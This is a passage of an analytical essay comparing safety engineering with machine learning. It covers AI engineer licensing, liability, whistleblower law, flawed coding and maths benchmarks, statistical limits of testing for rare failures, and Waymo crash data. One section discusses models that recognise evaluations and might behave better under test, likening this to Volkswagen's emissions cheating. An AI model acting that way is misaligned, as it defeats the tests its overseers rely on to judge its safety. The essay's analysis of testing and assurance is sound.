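Sharma proposes requiring a federal licence to build commercial AI products. A board of practitioners and members of the public would define the profession, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline people who broke them. Whoever gave final approval to a product would be responsible for all of the work, from the training data to the safety tests, as the Hyatt engineers were for the whole design.

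The main attraction of licensing is that an engineer could refuse an order. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean giving negligent care, and Sharma wants AI engineers to have the same protection. She suggests that if the profession prohibited the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not force its employees to release one. But the decision to release such models involves security, competition and scientific freedom, and it isn't obvious that AI engineers should make it for everyone else.

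Sharma takes seriously the usual objection to licensing, that professions use it to keep out competitors. She concedes that cosmetologists need about ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, and that medical boards often fail to discipline bad doctors. To address these problems, she proposes a well-funded board with many non-practitioners, and enforcement by a separate agency. Musselman and colleagues describe the regulation of professions as a matter for the states, so federal licensing would also break with custom. It does have a precedent, though, since the federal government licenses pilots.

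A bigger weakness is that Sharma would exempt research laboratories and open-source communities, on the grounds that they are not building products for the public. Frontier laboratories both do research and sell products, often with the same model. A licence that applied only to the product would not cover dangerous decisions made earlier. For commercial work, though, her rule would be stricter than the one for aircraft designers, because it would have no industrial exemption.

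Tobey, in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, writes that American courts have almost universally refused to hold software engineers to the professional standards of doctors and lawyers. Musser, in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025), adds that developers do not generally have to compensate people for economic losses from bad code. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi argues that the law should treat an occupation as a profession if its work depends on subjective judgement, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and is vital to society. He thought software development qualified but was less sure about AI, because he did not yet consider it essential and expected its methods to become more uniform.

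The legal standard can determine whether a developer is liable for a failure. Suppose a developer sells hospitals a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency, after testing it only at the hospital that supplied the training data. The program fails at another hospital and a patient dies. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was. Under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, a jury asks what a prudent developer would have done, and may decide that the whole industry is careless. Under the customary care standard, which courts apply to doctors, the jury asks only whether the developer departed from accepted practice. The patient's family would therefore lose under this standard if respected developers commonly test at only one hospital.

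In *AI Malpractice*, Choi favoured strict liability for the time being, and a customary care standard later for work that experts could not agree on. Later that year, he called fault the starting point for AI accountability. He noted that if developers don't know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability only punishes them, though he thought it was the right choice for people who believe AI isn't ready for release.

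Customary care suits a field with disagreements because it tolerates a respectable minority view. But under this standard "the profession sets the bar", as a review of Choi's work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, puts it. Safety engineers object to what AI laboratories customarily do, and a court that used those customs as its standard would excuse the practices that the engineers want to change.

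Lawsuits also come after the harm, and Choi acknowledges that a victim must prove an injury and its cause, which is difficult if somebody else has retrained the model. Individual engineers usually wouldn't have to pay, either. Employers share liability for their employees' negligence and have good reason to insure against it. Sharma expects them to buy malpractice insurance for licensed engineers too. But insurance cannot restore an engineer's right to practise after the loss of a licence.

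### What exists in 2026

Several recent state bills on AI and professional licensing concern existing professions. New York's Senate Bill 7263 would let people sue the owner or operator of a chatbot that gives advice reserved for licensed professionals. It excludes developers that only license the underlying technology to others, according to Yolin's *New York Bill Would Create Liability For Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (2026). A New Hampshire bill would bar anyone without a licence from using AI to provide a licensed service (BillTrack50, *NH SB640*, 2025). Neither bill would require the people who train the model to have a licence.

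Other proposals apply to products or companies. The Hawaii Senate's *SB 2923* (2026) would prohibit deploying an AI product until someone submits proof that it is safe. In October 2026, the Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* called for public licensing of frontier AI and dismissed as voluntary and non-binding a commitment that six companies had signed at the White House in September. According to EIN Presswire's *Technology and AI Luminary Neal Fishman Publishes Manifesto Calling for Global Licensing* (2026), the technology author Neal Fishman called for named decision-makers to be personally liable, but in a manifesto rather than a bill. The TIME essay *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* proposed an oath for AI engineers, but an engineer who broke it would face no professional penalty without a licence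 to lose.

Whistleblower protection is probably the closest thing to personal accountability in AI today. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide.

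The California protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. An engineer who notices a flaw that might kill five people has to rely on general employment law. That law mostly protects reports of lawbreaking, so it may not cover a report about a missing safety check that no law requires.

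The code of conduct also obliges a licensed engineer to report a colleague's misconduct, and an engineer can be disciplined for staying silent. The California act protects an employee who chooses to report a danger, but an employee who sees one and says nothing has broken no professional rule.

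## How machine learning researchers decide what works

Engineers accept a safety-critical design after an independent reviewer has checked it against written requirements. Machine learning researchers accept a method when it beats earlier methods on a shared test and rivals can run it and get the same result. Nobody has to approve the method first or explain why it works.

### Shared data, shared code and a public score

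Suppose a researcher has an idea for training a program that recognises objects in photographs. She downloads a public collection of labelled photographs and the code for the best existing method, which labels 90 percent of the test photographs correctly. She changes one part of the code, trains the program again and gets 91 percent. Within weeks she posts her code and a preprint, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. A rival reruns her code that evening and finds that half of the improvement came from training for longer. He keeps her change, adds one of his own and reaches 92 percent.

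Machine learning researchers share their data, share code that others can run from start to finish, and compete in challenges. A challenge has a public dataset, a defined task, a numerical measure of success and a public ranking of the competitors. The Stanford statistician David Donoho calls this way of working "frictionless reproducibility". In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he argues that it explains the speed of recent progress in AI better than any single invention does.

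In the mid-1980s, before the current machine learning boom, researchers in language processing and biometrics began to score each other's programs by measures fixed in advance. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for many of these contests. Biologists have competed since 1994 to predict the shapes of proteins. The 2012 round of ImageNet, an image recognition contest, changed machine learning the most. A neural network won, and researchers and investors then turned to neural networks in large numbers.

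Donoho argues that the method needs shared data, shared code and a common challenge. In the million-dollar Netflix contest, which ended in 2009, competitors had the same dataset and scoring rule but did not share their code, so they could not build on each other's programs. Researchers who share data and code without a challenge have no common goal. With all three, a researcher can rerun a new result within minutes of hearing about it. Before that was possible, people trying to reproduce a result often got stuck on steps the original team had never written down, and experienced researchers learned to distrust other groups' findings.

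Rerunning a rival's program is a kind of independent check. In one respect it is stricter than what DO-178C requires, because a rival has more reason than a colleague to look for mistakes. But it checks only whether the score is real, which is a much narrower question than whether the program is safe to use.

According to Donoho, researchers in fields that work this way document only what a specific program does on a specific dataset, by a specific measure, using public code. He admires this modesty. The literature becomes a record of what happened when people ran code, and so is "simply, true". In the example above, the true statement is that the rival's program labels 92 percent of those photographs correctly. That statement does not cover photographs taken in fog, or a car that brakes because of a label. A safety case has to cover such things, so making a product safe takes a good deal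 of work beyond getting a benchmark result.

Donoho admits that a winning entry may owe its success to random adjustments that happened to work, and he relies on the research community to notice. But convenience can sway the community. He describes the spread of Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells. At a first meeting, he and a biologist discussed whether they could trust it. A few meetings later, the message was that nobody would take their data seriously without it. Donoho studied the alternatives and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was so easy to use. He tells this as a success story, but a safety engineer would worry that people had stopped asking whether to trust Seurat before anyone had found out.

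### The alchemy quarrel

Donoho admits that he and many other mathematical scientists were shocked to find a research community working without theorems. One practical reason for working this way is that a researcher can often test a new idea in days, while a proof might take months and apply only to a simplified network. Benchmarks also rank methods by score, whether or not anyone can explain the results.

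Researchers argued about this in public in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". He was speaking at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, where he and Benjamin Recht had won an award for an influential older paper. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by a cryptography teacher, explains that he meant the field relied on more and more tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly. The post compares this with codes from before cryptography had a mathematical theory. The comparison is uncomfortable for anyone interested in safety, because a code can seem secure for years until somebody breaks it.

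Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that useful machines have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought demanding theory first was dangerous. Researchers had neglected neural networks for over ten years, he wrote, partly because nobody could prove that training them would succeed, even though it did in practice. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

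The two sides agreed more than the insults suggest. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said the problem was more about teaching than theory, and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could follow. He and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments. They did not want the field to slow down, but they objected to experiments whose only purpose was "beating benchmarks", and wanted researchers to change one thing at a time until they knew what caused a result.

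Some of their examples were more troubling than others. One model had stopped working after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague traced this to an ordinary bug, in which the software rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1 and made the program divide by zero. In two more troubling cases, adding up the same numbers in a different order could make the training process settle on a dramatically different solution. An engineer who has approved one version of a program would want to know whether the next training run will produce one that behaves the same way.

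LeCun is right that steam engines worked before thermodynamics, but their boilers also exploded and killed many people. Engineers made boilers safer with thicker metal, relief valves and inspections, and much of this work didn't depend on a complete theory of heat. A lack of theory therefore need not prevent safety engineering, but the fact that a machine works doesn't show that anyone has done that engineering.

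Almost nine years later, the argument over whether neural networks deserve their popularity is over. LeCun was right that researchers could make enormous progress without waiting for theory. Rahimi and Recht's complaint about benchmarks is still valid, and the scores now matter far more. In 2017 a misleading score mostly misled other researchers, but by 2026 OpenAI was using benchmark results in its decisions about releasing models.

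The openness that Donoho praises has also weakened at the large laboratories. He complained in 2023 that, with the exception of Meta, they often shared neither their data nor their models, so outsiders could not reproduce their work. He expected this to be temporary, but the leading commercial models of 2026 are still closed. Rivals can measure such a model's score but cannot retrain it with one change to find out what produced the score.

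### What the papers value

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied what researchers present as good about their own work. They chose 100 highly cited papers published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), reports that they examined more than 3,500 sentences for the values expressed. Two people separately labelled 40 percent of the papers. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is reasonable for a task that requires so much judgement.

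Performance was the most common value. It appeared in 87 percent of the papers in a 2021 draft of the study, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). In the published version, 15 percent of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1 percent discussed potential harms. Birhane and colleagues also found that highly cited papers had increasingly close ties to technology companies and elite universities.

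The 1 percent figure is easy to misread. Leaving hazards out of a paper is a problem only if nobody examines them later, and the study did not look at what happened later. A metallurgist who publishes a paper on a new alloy doesn't usually discuss plane crashes either. Other people analyse the hazards when a manufacturer wants to build a wing from the alloy. The study's sample also ends in 2019, a year before NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to other branches of computing, but covers only abstracts, where authors have little room for anything except their main result.

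Papers about safety allow a fairer comparison with the engineers. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases for papers on AI that mentioned words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after screening.

They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in the training data or corrupted images. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a network reaches its decisions. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as a program that tampers with its own reward signal.

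Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is a natural extension of older safety fields. They see a parallel between work on noisy data and reliability engineering, and another between the simulations used to train software agents and flight simulators. This overlap in subject matter is consistent with the National Academies committee's finding of minimal interaction between the two communities, because people can work on similar problems without reading each other's work.

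The overlap in method is smaller. Most often, the papers proposed an algorithm and tested it by experiment. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that such algorithms frequently lack rigorous guarantees. About 10 percent of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. Relatively few tested robots or other physical systems in the real world. A typical paper might show that one image classifier handles blurred photographs better than another. A safety engineer would also ask how blurred the photographs will be in use and what will protect people when the classifier fails.

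The review may have missed some engineering work because it excluded papers about a very particular application that offered no broader lessons. This makes sense in a review of general methods, but safety engineers usually work on particular applications, because the risk depends on the use. A careful safety argument for one railway's obstacle detector could easily have been excluded. The search also ended on 1 November 2023 and left out most of what researchers post on forums or publish without peer review.

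### Three faulty benchmarks

If a community uses benchmark scores to decide what works, its conclusions are only as reliable as those benchmarks. In 2026, audits found serious faults in three benchmarks that people had used to compare frontier models.

The first was SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source projects. The model reads the report and the code, then writes a fix. Hidden tests check that the fix solves the problem and breaks nothing else. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had many unfair tasks, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, with three engineers on each. The 500 best became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked the test to the company's framework for tracking dangerous capabilities, in which the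 ability to complete software tasks was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy.

Eighteen months after releasing the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or about 82 tasks. Many of the tests required details that the task description left out. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

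GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably because the problems and their solutions were public and had ended up in its training data. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's identification number.

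OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, but by July 2026 it had audited that one too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken overall.

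Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. It could have done so by guessing the hidden details, remembering the solution or submitting an incomplete fix that a weak test didn't catch.

The third benchmark, FrontierMath, is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch finished the first 300 problems in February 2025 and the 50 hardest that June, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. In May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that the institute had corrected 135 problems and removed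 12, together 42 percent of the original collection.

| Benchmark | Time in use before the audit results | Faulty tasks | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | About 82 of 138 audited | At least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | At least 8 months | 200 to 249 of 731 | 27% to 34% |
| FrontierMath | 11 to 15 months | 147 of 350 | 42% |

The auditors all had a stake in the benchmarks they criticised. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified, recommended SWE-Bench Pro and paid for the development of FrontierMath, which Epoch had built. They deserve credit for publishing such embarrassing results. They may not have been the first to notice the problems, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now also labels that benchmark "Flawed" after a separate review. Machine learning researchers do correct their mistakes, but they corrected these tests after people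 had already come to depend on them, much as laboratories correct their models under iterative deployment.

OpenAI began its first audit after the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. It wanted to know whether the models or the tests were to blame for the remaining failures. An audit that looks only at failures will find tests that reject good answers but not tests that accept bad ones, which worry a safety engineer more. The audit of SWE-Bench Pro did find some tests that accept bad answers, and human reviewers chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks.

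Whether such faults matter depends on how people use the score. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page on the news aggregator Backlist, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. The errors therefore mattered little to researchers who only wanted to know which model was better. They could matter more to a company that has promised to add safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks. If its model can do 55 percent of the tasks, but 16 percent of the tests reject every correct answer, the reported score is about 46 percent and the company adds no safeguards.

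### Checking the test before trusting it

Safety engineers try to find faults in their checking tools before they rely on the results. Under DO-178C, a manufacturer that uses a tool to do a required check, without verifying the tool's output, must first qualify the tool. This means writing down what the tool must do and showing that it does it. For example, if a tool reports which statements in a program the tests have run, engineers can give it small programs containing statements that they know never run, and check that it reports each of those statements as not run.

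Engineers also review the tests themselves against the software's requirements. This review is meant to catch the faults that OpenAI found. The task description gives no basis for a test that looks for "get_annotation", or for one that checks a feature nobody requested. The original programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, and had no reason to allow for every other correct fix.

OpenAI had three experts review each task in 2024, but at least 82 faulty tasks still got through. A more demanding check would be to ask several programmers to fix each problem without seeing the tests, then see whether all their correct fixes pass. That would probably have exposed the problem with the function name quickly, but it would not have stopped models from memorising public solutions. Memorisation can make a public benchmark useless over time, a problem that doesn't arise with the gauge a factory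 uses to measure bolts.

Researchers can reasonably object that qualification takes too long. Models more than tripled their scores on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months, so a test that took a year to qualify might be too easy by the time anyone could use it. AI may speed up the checking. OpenAI found that models can now inspect tests at a depth that used to be too expensive, but its agents found fewer broken tasks than the human engineers did. A model that checks a test for similar models may also make the same mistakes they do, just as the student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes as one another.

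Time pressure is a better excuse for relying on a faulty benchmark in research rankings than in safety decisions. A researcher may waste a few months on the wrong idea, and a rival will probably correct the mistake. But if a company uses a faulty benchmark to decide whether a model needs safeguards, it may release the model before anyone notices the fault.

### What publications leave out about companies

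Studies of publications describe what researchers choose to make public. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their focus on peer-reviewed work leaves out a significant part of AI safety research, including the constant output of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues analyzed are even further from daily work on a commercial product. A company could publish nothing about safety yet test its models carefully, or publish excellent safety papers that its product teams ignore. Counting papers cannot distinguish between these companies, nor can it show who has the power to delay a release or whether they have ever done so.

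Researchers probably take their habits with them when they join a company. The growing ties between highly cited papers and technology firms make this more likely, and OpenAI says that benchmark results inform its decisions about deployment and safety. But this is a company's general description of its own process, and it doesn't show how much the faulty scores influenced those decisions or whether correct scores would have changed any of them.

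## What testing can prove about rare failures

A model's perfect score on a benchmark with no faulty tasks is still weak evidence about a failure that happens once in a million uses, because the benchmark probably has only a few hundred tasks. Safety engineers distrust testing on its own largely for this reason, and they can calculate how little a test without failures proves.

### The failure-rate bound

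Take a machine that fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), which shrinks as either the rate or the time grows. An engineer who has watched t failure-free hours doesn't know λ, but she can rule out any rate so high that a clean run would have been a fluke. If she counts anything with less than a 5 percent chance as a fluke, the highest rate she cannot rule out satisfies

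e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/t ≈ 3/t

She can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the machine fails at most about 3/t times per hour. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the bound is about 3 failures per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. A machine that fails that often still has about a one in twenty chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure. The bound also works for separate trials, such as questions to a chatbot. After n trials without a failure, she can claim with the same confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

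A manufacturer would need about 3 billion failure-free test hours, or some 340,000 years on one aircraft, to show that a flight control system meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need 340 years. The target isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

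Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion about software in the same year. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to run one copy of such a system for about 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, they would need 114 years.

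Software can be given a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli explain that a program's faults are there from the start, but when it receives an input that triggers one depends on the outside world. Failures therefore occur unpredictably, much as they do with hardware. They thought this left engineers "in a terrible bind", wanting to use computers where lives were at stake but having no feasible way to show that the computers were reliable enough.

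Littlewood and Strigini included the observer's prior beliefs in the calculation. An observer who starts with no opinion and watches a program run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. To get even odds on a billion hours, the observer has to watch a billion hours. In another of their examples, an observer wants even odds on a million hours but will test for only 1,000. That observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

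### Bug fixes, spare versions and faster tests

Testers usually fix the faults they find, so a program should improve as testing goes on. But the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

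Butler and Finelli took a small experimental program from which testers had removed six bugs and assumed it would keep improving at the same pace. The program would then meet the aviation target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every fix works, whereas a bad fix can introduce a bug worse than the original.

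Running several versions of a program side by side doesn't avoid the problem. After Knight and Leveson's experiment, engineers can't assume that the versions fail independently, so they have to measure how often the versions fail together, and that rate must be below one in a billion. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Testers could run them for a century and probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent, and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

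Faster testing helps more, at least for some systems. If a program receives one input a day in service and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, they could meet the aviation target in about 16 months. This doesn't help with a flight computer, which already receives ten or more inputs every second. It looks more useful for a chatbot, since a laboratory can run thousands of prompts at once.

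Looking back at their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they thought the doubt now lay elsewhere, for example in the "oracle", which decides whether each answer is right. For a chatbot, the oracle is often another model. If it overlooks half of the bad answers, the true bound on the failure rate is twice the calculated one. If it always overlooks one kind of bad answer, testing more prompts won't reveal it.

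### Ten thousand clean prompts

Suppose a laboratory gives a model 10,000 test prompts and finds no dangerous answer. The failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion uses. The true number might be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower that limit to one in a million, the laboratory would need about 3 million prompts without a dangerous answer. Even then, a billion uses could produce 1,000 dangerous answers.

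Whether this matters depends on the failure. Preventing 300,000 wrong film release dates doesn't require safety engineering, although Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale. Other failures, such as giving working instructions for a poison, are serious even if they happen only once.

The bound also holds only if the test prompts resemble real use, each prompt is an independent trial, and the model stays the same. All three conditions usually fail for frontier models.

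Real use differs greatly from a test because attackers search for prompts that make a model fail. The National Academies committee gives the example of an image classifier that called a school bus an ostrich after someone changed the picture in a way people can't see. A tester could show the classifier ordinary photographs of buses for years without coming across that change. Machine learning has theorems that put an upper limit on how many errors a model will make on new data, but the committee notes that they rely on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

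A model that recognises tests causes a similar problem. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This matters only if the model behaves differently in tests. Suppose it behaves better in them, and recognises 90 percent of the 10,000 prompts as tests. Only the other 1,000 are evidence about real use, so the bound rises to 3 in 1,000. The tester probably doesn't know how many prompts the model recognised, or which ones.

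Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An inspector could in principle have found this behavior in the cars' code, but nobody yet knows how to reliably find similar behavior in a neural network's billions of parameters.

Test prompts may not be independent even without an attacker. If a tester writes 100 prompts and has a program reword each one 100 times, she has 10,000 prompts but may have little more evidence than the original 100 would give. Even 100 independent trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 3 percent. Attackers also make failures cluster after release. Once somebody finds a prompt that causes a failure, others copy it, so a failure that would turn up once in ten million random prompts can happen thousands of times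 in an afternoon.

Finally, laboratories keep updating their models. On a strict reading, every update resets the count of clean trials to zero, because the new version may fail where the old one didn't. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about bug fixes, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards. A laboratory that keeps its old count because an update was small needs a reason to think that a small change to a neural network has only small effects.

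Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that random testing and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) deliver "very low confidence" when used for assurance in critical applications. Such tests are still a good way to find faults, because one dangerous answer proves that a model can give dangerous answers, however unrepresentative the prompt was. The statistical limits matter only when a laboratory finds no failures and wants to draw a conclusion from that.

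### Five percent per image and one in a billion per hour

The National Academies committee compared the two professions' standards for error. In machine learning, an error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet, the image recognition benchmark, counts as excellent, while safety standards call for a failure rate below one in a billion in the most critical subsystems. The committee called the gap between 95 percent and 99.99999999 percent "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

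The longer percentage has one nine too many, since it corresponds to one failure in 10 billion. A bigger problem is that the ImageNet figure is an error rate per image, while the engineers' figure is a failure rate per hour. A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a classifier that is wrong 5 percent of the time would make 1,800 mistakes an hour. To make less than one mistake in a billion hours, it would have to be wrong about fewer than 3 images in 100 trillion. If every mistake about an image is a dangerous failure, the committee's comparison understates the gap by a factor of 36,000.

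Hardly any of an image classifier's mistakes are dangerous failures. A car's software can compare one image with the next, check the radar, and slow down when they disagree. Many mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of dog, don't affect when the car should brake. But a classifier that misses a pedestrian in one image may well miss her in the next fifty, so engineers can't treat the images as independent chances to detect her. Nobody can convert a 5 percent error rate per image into a rate of dangerous failures per hour without knowing the rest of the system.

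So the comparison doesn't measure the gap, but the committee's main point still holds. A benchmark of ordinary size can't show that a failure rate is low enough for a critical system. Even a perfect score on 50,000 images is consistent with an error rate of 6 in 100,000, which is about two errors an hour for this camera.

### Statistics from the road

Tests before release can prove little about rare failures, so a developer can release a system carefully and count the failures that occur in use. This is the statistical case for iterative deployment, and the best evidence for it comes from self-driving cars.

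*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same bound to cars. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse than human drivers, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were somewhat better would take billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety before they went on sale.

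Ten years later, one company has nearly driven the 275 million miles, with paying passengers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its comparison with human drivers gives the following approximate numbers of crashes:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
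| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |

Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from police records and mileage data for the same cities. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It raises the human figure for injury crashes because people don't report about 32 percent of them. It does not make this correction for serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers a little.

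Waymo has driven enough miles to support statistical conclusions about serious injuries. In Los Angeles, it recorded no serious-injury crashes in 67 million miles. The bound puts its rate at no more than 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the 0.15 that Waymo calculates for human drivers there. The evidence about deaths is much weaker because, at RAND's figure, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance, too few for a precise comparison. Waymo also changed its software over the several years it took to drive these miles, so the results cover a series of systems rather than just the current one.

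Waymo chose the method and has an obvious interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, its own analysis of federal crash reports. The analysis covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

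Self-driving companies had to report incidents that an ordinary driver would never tell the police about, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. The IIHS team judged that only 22 percent of 736 crashes were serious enough for a reasonable person to report. Only 64 of these involved a Waymo car without a human supervisor, so the results for single cities are uncertain, ranging from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin.

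IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. A count of failures is of little use to outsiders who don't know how often the system ran without failing. IIHS also warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as the fleets grow.

Even with these limits, the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but that doesn't mean the public should be satisfied. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that people will tolerate only a hundredth of the risk from a self-driving car that they accept from a human driver, and a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes still leaves a twentieth of them.

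This method suits cars because human drivers set a low standard. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's human benchmark is about one serious crash in 190,000 hours, roughly 5,000 times the rate regulators permit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft. At the same speed, all of Waymo's driving amounts to roughly 11 million hours. To demonstrate the aviation rate, the company would need almost 300 times as many hours with no failures.

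People on the road also bear the risk while the statistics build up, as they did when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Waymo says it uses a safety case, rather than these statistics, to judge whether its cars are ready. It describes its crash data as a check afterward.

Language models would be harder to monitor in this way. A crash is hard to miss, but a company may never learn that somebody followed its chatbot's bad medical advice. There is also no agreed figure for how often people make the same mistakes, and the laboratories hold most of the data on use. Counting could still work for frequent, limited harms. But a laboratory can't responsibly wait for enough cases to calculate a rate when a single failure might kill thousands of people.

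### How engineers manage without the number

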